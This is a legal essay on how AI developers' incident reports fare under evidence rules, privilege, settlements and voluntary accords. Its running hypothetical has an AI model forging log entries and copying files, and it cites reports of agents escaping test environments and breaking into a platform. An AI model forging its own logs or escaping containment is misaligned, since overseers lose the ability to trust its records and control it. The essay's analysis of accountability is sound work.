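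The appeals court had excluded the interview mainly because the engineer had a strong motive to give a slanted account. In *Hoffman v. Palmer*, Frank (1942) compared the interview to ship captains' accounts of disasters, in which, as an earlier judge had put it, "the waves are almost always mountain high".

An AI developer might do better than the railroad under the Supreme Court's reasoning. Tarn can't prevent the next escape without finding out how the last one happened, so it could argue that investigating failures is part of building models. But it would still have to answer Frank's objection, because its investigators knew a lawsuit was likely. Under the modern federal rule, a judge can exclude even a routine record if the opponent shows it is untrustworthy. In California, the company offering the record has to show it is trustworthy.

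A legal duty to write the report might not do much to make it admissible. Railroads already had to send federal regulators monthly accident reports under oath, and Congress had barred the use of those reports in damages suits. The court inferred that Congress would not have wanted juries to see a railroad's internal statements either. Similarly, California's SB 813 makes certain audits relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't expressly lift the hearsay rule.

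Tarn's engineers can still describe the safeguards in court and answer questions about them. Tarn can also offer its computer logs. Automatic entries are generally not hearsay, because only a person can make a "statement" under the federal rule. But Tarn would have to prove that the logs were authentic, which could be difficult if its model had forged some of the entries.

A company that blames its model may have little defence. The nonprofits cite a California law that prevents a developer from avoiding liability by claiming its AI caused the harm autonomously.

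### Official reports

Courts are more willing to admit a government investigator's report than a company's own findings. Under *Rule 803*, either side in a civil case can use factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the opponent shows that the findings are untrustworthy.

In July 1982 a Navy training plane crashed in Alabama, killing the instructor, Barbara Rainey, and her student. Their spouses sued Beech, the plane's manufacturer, blaming a fault in the fuel system. Beech relied on a report that a Navy officer had completed within six weeks of the crash. In it, he concluded that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep a proper distance from another plane.

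In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could see the conclusions in a government investigative report, as well as the observations behind them, if they were trustworthy and based on a factual investigation. The court listed four things a judge might consider: how promptly the investigator worked, the investigator's skill, whether there was a hearing, and whether the prospect of litigation might have biased the report, for which it cited *Palmer v. Hoffman*.

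An official report may not be disinterested. The Navy was investigating a crash during its own training exercise. The officer also wrote that a loss of engine power remained possible, but the trial judge left that sentence out of the version the jury saw.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether a jury could see legal conclusions in an official report, but the federal appeals court that covers California later held in *Sullivan v. Dollar Tree Stores* (2010) that a jury could not. A regulator's finding that an agent escaped through an unpatched server could therefore be evidence, but probably not a sentence calling the developer negligent. California's own rule, which is narrower, covers a public employee's record of an act, condition or event and doesn't mention investigative findings, so the state may have to call its investigators as witnesses.

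This exception doesn't cover a private evaluator's report, however careful the work. OpenAI couldn't use it to introduce a report by METR, for example, because METR is not a public office.

The Rainey case also shows how the law deals with selective quotation. Barbara Rainey's husband, himself a Navy instructor, had written the investigator a long letter blaming the engine. Beech's lawyers asked him in court about two passages that seemed to support pilot error, and the judge stopped the husband's lawyer from asking about the rest. The Supreme Court held that this had given the jury a distorted picture. The same principle protects a company when an opponent misleadingly quotes one sentence of an incident report without the next, but it doesn't let the company introduce the whole report.

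### Safety fixes made afterwards

Rule 407, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), bars evidence of safety measures taken after an accident when a party offers it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to encourage companies to fix whatever went wrong. Without it, a jury could treat a repair as an admission of fault, and lawyers might advise the company to wait until the case was over.

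California's rule bars evidence of a later fix only when it is offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule did not apply to strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. Someone suing over a defective AI product in California may therefore be able to use evidence of a later fix that a federal court would exclude.

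California probably can't use OpenAI's move to more isolated test environments to prove that the earlier tests were careless. But if an OpenAI witness testified that better isolation had been impossible in July, the state could point out how soon the company introduced it. OpenAI could avoid this by conceding that the change had been feasible. The state may also be able to use a later fix to contradict a witness, but judges usually apply this exception narrowly because almost any fix seems to contradict a claim that the company had been careful.

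The rule protects repairs but does not always cover the investigation that led to them. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer's analysis of an accident was not itself a safety measure. A court could treat the description in OpenAI's 26 August post of what the agents can do as an analysis of the attack. The post's promise to invest "significantly more" in stopping misaligned behaviour, quoted by the L.A. Times, looks more like a safety measure. A judge could therefore admit the description and exclude the promise.

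| Subject | Federal rule | California Evidence Code |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's own statements | 801(d)(2) | Sections 1220–1222 |
| Business records | 803(6) | Section 1271 |
| Official records and reports | 803(8) | Section 1280 |
| Completing a misleading quotation | 106 | Section 356 |
| Later safety fixes | 407 | Section 1151 |
| Settlements | 408 | Sections 1152 and 1154 |

### What a company can keep confidential

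The rules discussed so far determine what a jury may see, while a privilege lets a company withhold a document even from investigators and opposing parties. The most important is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice.

In 1976 the drug company Upjohn learned that a foreign subsidiary had made suspicious payments to government officials. Its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed staff. The tax authorities demanded the answers, but in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege could cover what employees below senior management told the company's lawyers, if the lawyers needed the information to advise the company. The privilege did not cover the underlying facts, so the tax authorities could still ask the same employees what had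 happened. Likewise, if Tarn told its lawyer about a forged log entry, the privilege would not cover the fact that the entry was forged.

Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege, since a court can order disclosure if the other side has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Courts protect a lawyer's own opinions more strongly than other work product.

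A ruling against the bank Capital One shows that hiring an investigator through a law firm may not be enough. In 2019 a hacker obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States. Capital One already had a contract with the cybersecurity company Mandiant to respond to breaches. Its outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work, but under the lawyers' direction, and Mandiant sent them its report.

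Customers sued Capital One and asked for the report Mandiant had written. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. The court concluded that Mandiant would have written a very similar report even if Capital One had not expected lawsuits. Capital One had initially paid for the work from a budget it classed as a business expense, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

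AI developers may have an even harder time with this argument. Tarn's safety framework requires a full investigation after every serious incident. If Tarn has promised the public that it will investigate even when no one sues, it will struggle to convince a judge that it wrote the report because of a lawsuit.

A company that publishes a privileged report normally loses the privilege for whatever it publishes. The effect on related material is less certain. When a company intentionally discloses privileged material in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, Rule 502 extends the loss of privilege to other documents on the same subject only if fairness requires considering them together. The rule doesn't directly cover a blog post, and some courts have let companies keep the rest confidential after a purely public disclosure. A company takes a bigger risk if it relies on the investigation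 in court. In *Wellpoint Health Networks v. Superior Court* (1997), a California appeals court indicated that an employer who defends itself by pointing to an adequate investigation can't then withhold that investigation as privileged.

A company that gives the report only to a regulator may still lose privilege over it. Most federal appeals courts have refused to let companies share a document with the government and keep it privileged against everyone else, and a California appeals court did the same in *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004).

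A company must therefore decide after an incident whether to publish its findings, and either choice has drawbacks. If Tarn publishes a frank report, it may reassure customers and officials, but it also gives claimants an account that they can use in court and Tarn mostly can't. If it keeps the report privileged, customers have to take its word that it investigated properly.

Some companies run two investigations of the same incident and try to keep one confidential. After hackers stole customers' card details from the retailer Target in 2013, one team carried out an ordinary technical inquiry while another worked for the company's lawyers. In 2015, a federal judge largely upheld the confidentiality of the lawyers' investigation. Readers of a published report should consider whether a confidential one also exists. If the published report doesn't address who knew what, the company's lawyers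 may have decided to cover that in the confidential one.

### A privilege for self-criticism

Companies have often asked courts to protect candid internal reviews even when no lawyer was involved. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to make the hospital disclose the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death, because doctors might stop criticising one another if their remarks could be used in a malpractice suit.

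Few courts have extended this idea far beyond hospitals. The Supreme Court refused in 1990 to create a privilege for universities' confidential tenure reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court ordered a cruise line to hand over routine safety reviews from before an accident. California courts can't create new privileges because the Evidence Code leaves that to the legislature, and a state appeals court rejected this privilege in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

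The argument for the privilege is stronger for AI than for cruise ships. Outsiders depend heavily on what developers tell them, so the public loses more when engineers write guardedly. An engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read an assessment may well leave out the most useful parts, or explain them by phone instead. If a company can protect its assessments only by putting lawyers in charge of them, the lawyers may decide what the engineers write down.

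But the privilege could hide the best evidence from people an AI system has injured, since a critical internal review may be the only document that records what managers knew. Companies already have good reasons to look for faults without it, such as avoiding the next accident. The privilege might not make staff much more candid either, if managers discourage criticism for other reasons. KPBS reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

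A legislature could choose a narrower rule than a general privilege, like the old railroad law. Developers would have to give the state a full account of every incident. Injured people could not use that account in a damages suit, but they could still demand the underlying logs and emails. This seems better than a general privilege because the state would learn more and claimants would lose only the use of the company's account.

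### What only an adjudication can do

California's suit against OpenAI could produce better information even if the state doesn't win. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. In discovery, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath.

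Ho's other possible benefit is an injunction, a court order that could require OpenAI to improve its monitoring and safeguards. A court can punish a company that disobeys one. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI could end that pause when it judged the safeguards good enough, but it would need a court's permission to end an injunction.

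A judgment can also settle a fact for later cases. The SEC sued Parklane Hosiery over a document the company had sent to shareholders about a merger, and after a trial the court found the document misleading. Shareholders had brought their own suit over the same document. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court held that Parklane could not dispute the finding again in that suit, even though the shareholders had taken no part in the SEC's case.

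If Parklane had beaten the SEC, it could not have used that victory to stop the shareholders from trying to prove their case, because no court had yet heard them. The rule also applies only if the first court actually decided the issue and its judgment depended on that decision. A judge can still refuse to apply the rule if doing so would be unfair, for instance because so little was at stake in the first case that the company had no reason to defend itself properly.

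If California proves that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading, customers or victims of a hack may be able to use that finding in their own suits. They would have to wait until OpenAI's appeals were over, since a California judgment is not final for this purpose before then. They would still have to prove the parts of their claims that the state's case did not cover, such as their own losses.

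Some agency decisions have similar force. The federal trademark board refused to register the name Sealtite for one company's fasteners because it was too close to another's Sealtight. In *B&B Hardware v. Hargis* (2015), the Supreme Court held that such a decision could bind the two companies in a later lawsuit if the usual conditions were met. The board had heard both sides and decided their dispute. An office that only receives and reviews incident reports, as California's does under SB 53, makes no such decision.

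California's trial courts must follow a published appeals decision, but a San Francisco trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges. One appeal could therefore decide whether the risk of escaping agents can be a public nuisance, and the answer would apply to every developer in the state, including those that were never part of the case.

A settlement usually leaves the disputed facts undecided, so a claimant who sues later has to prove everything from the beginning. Rule 408 bars using the settlement to show that the original claim was valid. The parties can agree to include findings, but a company that expects more lawsuits has good reason to refuse. A court can still enforce the promises in the settlement. Myrow says that court cases can reveal a lot about what technology companies do in private, but only if the parties don't settle before trial.

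### One report, six sentences

Suppose the firm whose files Tarn's model copied sues Tarn for negligence in federal court. On 20 March, Tarn's head of safety had written an incident report for the chief executive and a few managers, and the general counsel had added one sentence of legal advice to it.

| Sentence in the report | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model forged 14 log entries and copied 300 files." | Admissible against Tarn | An employee wrote it about a matter within the job |
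| "In January an engineer warned that the model could edit its own log." | Admissible against Tarn | Both the engineer and the author worked for Tarn, and the warning helps to show what Tarn knew |
| "Our monitoring was as good as any in the industry." | Inadmissible for Tarn | It is Tarn's own hearsay, so Tarn needs a witness |
| "We should have told the state by 16 March." | Privileged | It is the general counsel's confidential legal advice |
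| "On 9 March we moved the log to a server the model can't reach." | Usually inadmissible against Tarn | It describes a later safety fix |
| "The model never opened the copied files." | Usually inadmissible for Tarn | It is hearsay, unless Tarn needs it to correct a misleading quotation |

The last two could change during the trial. If Tarn's witness testifies that nobody could have protected the log sooner, the other firm can bring up the move on 9 March. If the other firm's lawyer reads out the sentence about 300 copied files in a way that implies the model had read them, the judge may let Tarn add that the model never opened them.

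Tarn can black out the general counsel's sentence and hand over the rest of the report. But if it publishes the whole report to reassure its customers, it will probably lose privilege over that sentence, and the Attorney General could then quote it in a case about the late report.

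## How private findings come to displace public ones, and the case for relying on them

Rules of evidence can keep a company's report from a jury, but judges, regulators and politicians can still rely on it. A private finding displaces a public one when an authority that could have decided whether a company obeyed the law accepts the company's answer or never takes up the question. This can happen without anyone intending it, and there are sometimes good reasons for it.

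### Judges who infer compliance from a policy

After Congress banned employment discrimination in 1964, American employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures, although the law didn't expressly require either. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that judges increasingly treated the mere existence of these policies and procedures as a sign that an employer had not discriminated. The paper calls this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what courts think the law requires.

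In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, taking every fiftieth opinion in date order from a legal database. Trained law students recorded how the judge had treated 45 types of structure. A judge "deferred" to a structure by using it as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. The students did not count an opinion as deference if the judge examined the structure even briefly, so the study probably understates how often judges accepted weak policies.

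One example is *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), in which an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. She testified that she and several coworkers were too afraid to use it. The judge acknowledged the policy's flaws but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

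Trial judges deferred to at least one structure in 20–30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. The researchers found no deference in the appeals courts before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30% of appeals opinions. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when the law required judges to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives.

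Krieger and colleagues used the same opinions to study who won. For each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, enough to turn an even chance into one in four. The odds were about 70% lower when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate, so employers did almost as well when the judge had not examined it.

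These figures don't prove that deference caused employers to win. A judge might decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards, or might not examine it because the employee's other evidence was weak. The researchers found the same pattern among 450 rulings on employers' requests to win without a trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. They took this as a sign that judges were not deliberately using policies as an excuse. That seems plausible, but they had no direct measure of how strong each employee's evidence was.

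Some structures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that plans with hiring targets, for which the government holds a company accountable, increased the number of women and minority managers. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on a later book by Edelman, discusses when merely symbolic structures might become effective. The criticism is therefore mainly of judges who don't check whether a company's structures work.

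A judge in an AI case could easily make the same mistake, because the judge can't observe whether managers took care but can see that the company had a safety framework, a safety committee and an outside audit. Like the employees in the study, the patient suing Tarn over a deleted allergy note has little power, whereas a state attorney general can insist on evidence of whether the framework worked.

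Privacy law offers a closer comparison. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) argues that training sessions, checklists and paper trails are standing in for real protection. Waldman interviewed engineers and privacy staff at technology companies, and one former Google employee recalled a manager explaining that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The interviews show how some companies treat compliance, but not how common this is.

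Waldman also examined the 2012 assessment in which PwC cleared Google's privacy programme. PwC repeated the wording of the FTC's order and cited Google's own answers as evidence that Google had met it. Waldman worked from a redacted copy, so the full report may contain more. But if the visible pages are typical, the FTC received Google's description of its privacy programme, signed by PwC but with little independent testing.

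### Regulators that depend on company information

Regulators often know less than the companies they supervise. Lancieri, a legal scholar, argues that this gap, together with the market power of large data companies, lets companies behave strategically and undermine compliance with privacy law.

In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* examines how more than 2,500 apps in Spain's Google Play store responded, and finds that their stated privacy policies diverged from their actual data transfers. According to the paper, studies that rely on companies' own reports of compliance may systematically understate violations. A regulator that read only the policies would have the same problem.

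Researchers could at least check where an app sent its data, but a regulator examining an unreleased AI model usually has to start with the incidents the developer reports.

The company also decides what counts as an incident. In an earlier example, an auditor sampled 40 of the 300 episodes that Tarn had recorded as incidents. Suppose Tarn's engineers had logged another 50 escapes as "configuration errors". Neither the auditor nor the lawyer who decides what to report to the state would have seen them. This could happen without anyone at Tarn hiding anything, because an engineer who fixes a faulty network setting may sincerely regard the escape as a configuration error.

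Companies' categories can also enter legislation. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI, one day after the White House issued an executive order on frontier AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a developer was offering a complete framework while Washington was still looking for an approach. OpenAI proposed turning recent and pending state laws into federal law. Some of those state laws already build on developers' own frameworks, so a category could pass from a company's policy into state law and then into federal law.

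A company can properly propose legislation, and Congress can reject or rewrite the proposal. But legislators who lack their own technical staff risk adopting a company's definition of a dangerous model because no one else has offered a workable one.

### Settlements that leave the facts undecided

A regulator that does bring a case may still settle it without a finding. In "Against Settlement" (1984), the Yale law professor Owen Fiss argued that courts interpret the public values in statutes and the constitution as well as resolving disputes, and that a settlement can resolve a dispute without that interpretation.

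Fiss called settlement "the civil analogue of plea bargaining". A poorer party may accept a bad offer because it needs the money now or can't afford a trial. The person who signs for an organisation or a group may not speak for its members. If one side later asks a judge to enforce or change the agreement, the judge has no trial record showing what went wrong.

Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied in "For Reconciliation" (1985) that people can find justice in their own communities and relationships, not only through the state. Carrie Menkel-Meadow argued in "Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?" (1995) that a dispute belongs largely to the people in it, who can often agree on remedies that suit them better than a winner-take-all verdict.

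These replies are most persuasive when the parties are private individuals who must keep dealing with each other. An attorney general who sues an AI company is acting for the public, and millions of people with an interest in the outcome take no part in the negotiations. But Menkel-Meadow's point about remedies still applies. In its 2025 agreement with California, OpenAI made commitments about how its board would handle safety, and a court might never have ordered these after a trial.

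American judges had a similar argument over a settlement with the bank Citigroup. In October 2011 the SEC accused Citigroup of selling investors a $1 billion fund of mortgage-related assets without disclosing that it had helped choose the assets and was betting against them. Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the deal. He wrote that it was "neither fair, nor reasonable, nor adequate, nor in the public interest", because he had no proven or admitted facts to judge it by. He also thought the public had a strong interest in knowing whether the bank had done what the SEC alleged.

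In June 2014 a federal appeals court overturned Rakoff's decision, holding that a judge may not require the SEC to prove its allegations before approving a settlement. "Trials are primarily about the truth," the court wrote. "Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism." He reluctantly approved the deal that August, nearly three years after the SEC proposed it.

The SEC had also taken a Citigroup manager, Brian Stoker, to trial over the same fund, and in July 2012 a jury found him not liable. The verdict supports the appeals court's view, because it shows how easily the SEC might have lost to Citigroup and recovered nothing. But the trial also gave Stoker a public answer to the allegations against him, which the settlement never gave Citigroup or its investors.

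The SEC partly accepted the criticism in 2013, when it announced that it would demand admissions in some cases but continue to settle most without them. If California's suit against OpenAI ends in a settlement without findings, the most detailed public accounts of the Hugging Face break-in may remain those that the companies published or commissioned.

### Self-policing as government policy

A government can also decide not to make rules. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full.

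| Layer | What the company promises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and ensure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | The staff who run the controls |
| Internal team | To confirm that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Other employees |
| Outside assessment | To have an independent body assess whether the controls work as intended | An auditor or evaluator working with the company |
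| Board oversight | To have directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | An independent committee of the company's own board |

The last column lists no public officials. The outside auditor judges whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

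The AI Responsibility Accord also contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", a phrase Israel National News quotes from CNN. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the accord was a change of direction, because in June the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government itself to scrutinise frontier models before release.

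On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By then each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company's own directors may therefore be the first to judge whether it has kept its promise to the president.

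The signatories left room for legislation, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Supporters of the accord disagreed about what should follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

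Amodei's reading has a precedent in California, which turned voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties within a few years. But voluntary promises can also make a law seem less urgent, especially if the companies publish four layers of favourable reports and Congress has no independent evidence to compare them with.

So far the accord has taken the place of new federal rules without ending enforcement of existing law. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and a federal task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). California sued OpenAI seven weeks after the signing. The accord might help the FTC, since a company that publicly promises an outside audit and skips it may have misled its customers.

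### The case for relying on companies

A company has the model, the logs and the people who built both. Its engineers can rerun a failed test the same afternoon, while a judge may need weeks of expert testimony to understand what the test measured. Regulators can hire specialists, but developers compete for the same people and can usually pay them more. Agencies also struggle to keep up with fast-changing technology, as supporters of SB 813 argued.

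Companies can also act much faster than courts. OpenAI halted work on its most advanced models without a court order after one of them escaped onto the internet in September. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the case about tugs without radios, the appeals court ruled more than four years after the gale. A developer that waited that long to learn whether its safeguards were reasonable would have replaced the model many times by then.

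Perhaps the best argument for relying on companies' own findings is that penalties can discourage candour. If a regulator learns of most failures from the companies themselves and punishes every admission, it will punish the companies that look hardest for failures. Tarn could avoid the next penalty by running fewer tests or keeping shorter logs. The public might then know less about the danger, even with more enforcement.

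In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a theory of enforcement partly around this problem. They picture a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, the regulator persuades and advises, which is enough for most companies. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then civil penalties, then criminal charges, and finally revokes its licence. The severe penalties at the top make persuasion more effective, because companies know what may follow if they refuse to cooperate.

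Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes rules for its own circumstances and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The company's own compliance staff do most of the inspecting, while the agency checks their work and can prosecute violations. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator, in case the regulator became too friendly with the industry. California's SB 53 resembles enforced self-regulation, but no official approves a developer's framework or routinely inspects its compliance.

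Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained when a government should regulate a company's planning in "Management-Based Regulation" (2003). A regulator can require a particular technology, such as a filter, but this works badly when companies differ a great deal, because the same filter won't suit every factory. It can instead require a particular result, such as a limit on emissions, but this works badly when it can't measure the result. When neither approach works well, the regulator can require each company to identify its own hazards, plan how to control them and keep records. American food safety rules use this approach for seafood and meat, where inspectors can't test every fish for bacteria.

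Frontier AI fits this description well, because developers build different systems and nobody can yet measure the risk of catastrophe directly. But a company can write an excellent plan and ignore it, particularly if following it would cost more than the company itself stands to lose by ignoring it. Coglianese and Lazer therefore thought regulators still had to oversee both the planning and how companies carried out their plans.

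There is some evidence that compulsory planning helps. Lori Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants and found that releases of toxic chemicals fell further in the 14 states that required reduction plans. But the plants reported their own releases, so part of the drop could come from changes in reporting.

### When self-regulation changes conduct

In "Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic" (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested when companies keep such commitments, using data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and promptly corrected their own violations.

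Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace traditional enforcement.

The two results about regulators can both be true, because a manager can take a voluntary commitment seriously and still be more careful when an inspector visits often. A company that joins a voluntary program only to escape a threatened penalty may do the minimum and stop once the threat has passed.

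Facilities chose whether to join the programme, so unmeasured differences between them could explain some of the results. As with the Gujarat trial, results on air pollution may not carry over to AI. Even so, the study gives little support to the accord's version of self-policing, which has no official surveillance. The companies with the worst safety records may also be the least likely to benefit from self-policing.

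### Evidence for a decision, or the decision itself

A regulator or court can use a company's safety findings as evidence for its own decision, or accept them in place of making one. Most arguments for relying on these findings support only using them as evidence.

Tarn's engineers are worth listening to because of their expertise, but that expertise doesn't justify letting them decide whether Tarn broke the law, just as a surgeon's skill doesn't justify letting the surgeon decide a malpractice case.

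The need for speed can justify acting on a company's finding before anyone has confirmed it. If Tarn's staff think a model has escaped, they should shut it down at once. A court can still decide three years later whether Tarn was careless, without delaying the shutdown. The wait may harm people seeking compensation, but letting Tarn decide whether it was careless would do little to help them.

The argument from candour supports smaller penalties for companies that come forward, and a regulator can reduce a penalty and still make a finding. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will normally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, but it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. Companies may fear a finding more than pilots do, because injured people could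 use it in their own lawsuits. A legislature might therefore also need a rule like the one that kept railroads' accident reports out of damages suits.

The cost of investigation comes closest to justifying reliance on a company's own findings. No government can investigate every report that finds no violations, so it will accept most of them by default, as European authorities normally do with a declaration of conformity. This is reasonable if the authority checks enough reports to make filing a false one risky and can reopen any case later. Short and Toffel's results, and the random rechecks in Gujarat, suggest that these checks matter a great deal.

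The cost of a trial also limits Fiss's argument. If Tarn files a report nine days late and admits it, the public would learn almost nothing from a trial, and a settlement is probably better for everyone. A public decision is worth much more when the law is unclear and other companies face the same question, such as whether the risk of agents escaping is a public nuisance.

A public decision can also depend too heavily on a private one. The judge in *Leopold* had full authority and heard both sides, yet accepted a policy that sent complaints to the alleged harasser. If a judge rules that an AI company took reasonable care because it had a safety framework, the ruling will bind the parties even if nobody asked whether the company followed the framework. Readers of such a judgment should check whether the judge examined how the framework worked in practice, and be cautious about relying on the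 result if not.

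## Rules for keeping company assessments and legal findings apart

Confusion between a company's assessment and a legal finding often begins with a press release, and careful wording can prevent much of it. Journalists, buyers, regulators, judges and legislators can also take precautions, though each precaution has drawbacks.

### Writing a company statement

A company should use separate sentences for what happened, whether it followed its own framework, and what it believes the law required. If it claims to have met a standard, it should name the document and version, since some developers, such as Anthropic, have more than one. It should also say who the investigators were, who paid them and what they examined. An outside reviewer's opinion covers only what the reviewer examined, so the company should never describe a review as clearance.

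Suppose Tarn, the invented developer whose model forged log entries, drafts a four-line statement in May. It has also hired Corrin, an invented security company, to test its repairs. An editor could rewrite the statement like this:

| Tarn's draft | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|
| "We recently resolved a minor technical issue." | "On 1 March we discovered that an unreleased model had forged 14 log entries and copied 300 files from another company's server. On 9 March we moved the log to a server the model can't reach." |
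| "Our investigation confirmed that we complied with the law." | "We told the state on 25 March. California requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days. We believe this one did not qualify, because it did not materially increase catastrophic risk. No regulator or court has decided whether we are right." |
| "We followed our rigorous safety policies throughout." | "Version 3 of our safety framework requires a full investigation and a report to the authorities within 30 days. We believe we did both." |
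| "Independent experts have cleared our safeguards." | "We paid Corrin to test the new log server for two weeks in April. Corrin could not alter the log. It did not examine our other safeguards or whether we obeyed the law." |

The second line of the draft is the worst because Tarn's investigators could confirm the dates but not what the statute means. The rewritten version shows that Tarn took 24 days and that its defence depends on how it interprets "catastrophic risk".

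Tarn's lawyers will dislike the new statement, since the firm that owned the files could use the admissions in court. If Tarn isn't ready to take a legal position, it can leave its position out and say only when it reported the incident. Customers would learn less, but Tarn would not be giving them false assurance.

Early statements should also keep facts apart from explanations, which often change. Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin of Encode, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The misconfiguration was a fact, but its importance was a matter of judgement, and Anthropic's own researchers later called the models' behaviour misaligned. A company that delays its explanation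 may look evasive for a few weeks.

### Verbs for journalists and buyers

A journalist can avoid most mistakes by choosing a verb that fits the stage a case has reached:

- **The company publishes its own account:** "Tarn says" or "Tarn reports".
- **A paid reviewer gives an opinion:** "a firm that Tarn hired concluded".
- **An authority sends a subpoena:** "is investigating" or "has demanded records".
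- **Someone sues:** "alleges".
- **The parties settle:** "agreed to pay", with a note on whether the company admitted anything.
- **An agency with power to decide the case rules against the company:** "found that Tarn broke the rule", with a note on any appeal.
- **A civil court rules against the company:** "found liable". "Guilty" is for criminal cases.

A journalist should rarely describe a company as "cleared." If a judge dismisses a suit against it, the journalist should give the reason, which may have nothing to do with the company's conduct.

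These verbs make headlines duller, and "alleges" can make well-documented conduct sound doubtful. When the company has conceded a fact, "admits" is fairer and stronger.

A buyer can also ask the supplier to put its claims in the contract. If Tarn advertises that it complies with the law but won't promise this to a hospital in writing, the hospital has reason to doubt the claim. A small customer may not have the bargaining power to insist on this, but it can still ask for the full audit report, including the pages on limitations.

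### What regulators should collect and decide

A regulator should order a company to preserve evidence within days of an incident, before logs expire or engineers retrain the model. Under aviation law, anyone who knowingly removes, conceals or withholds part of a crashed civil aircraft without authority can go to prison for up to ten years (GovInfo, *Title 49—Transportation*). For AI, the equivalent of wreckage would include the exact version of the model, the test environment and the logs. Storing all this is expensive, and the company may urgently need to repair the same systems, so the order should let it save a copy and then make the repair.

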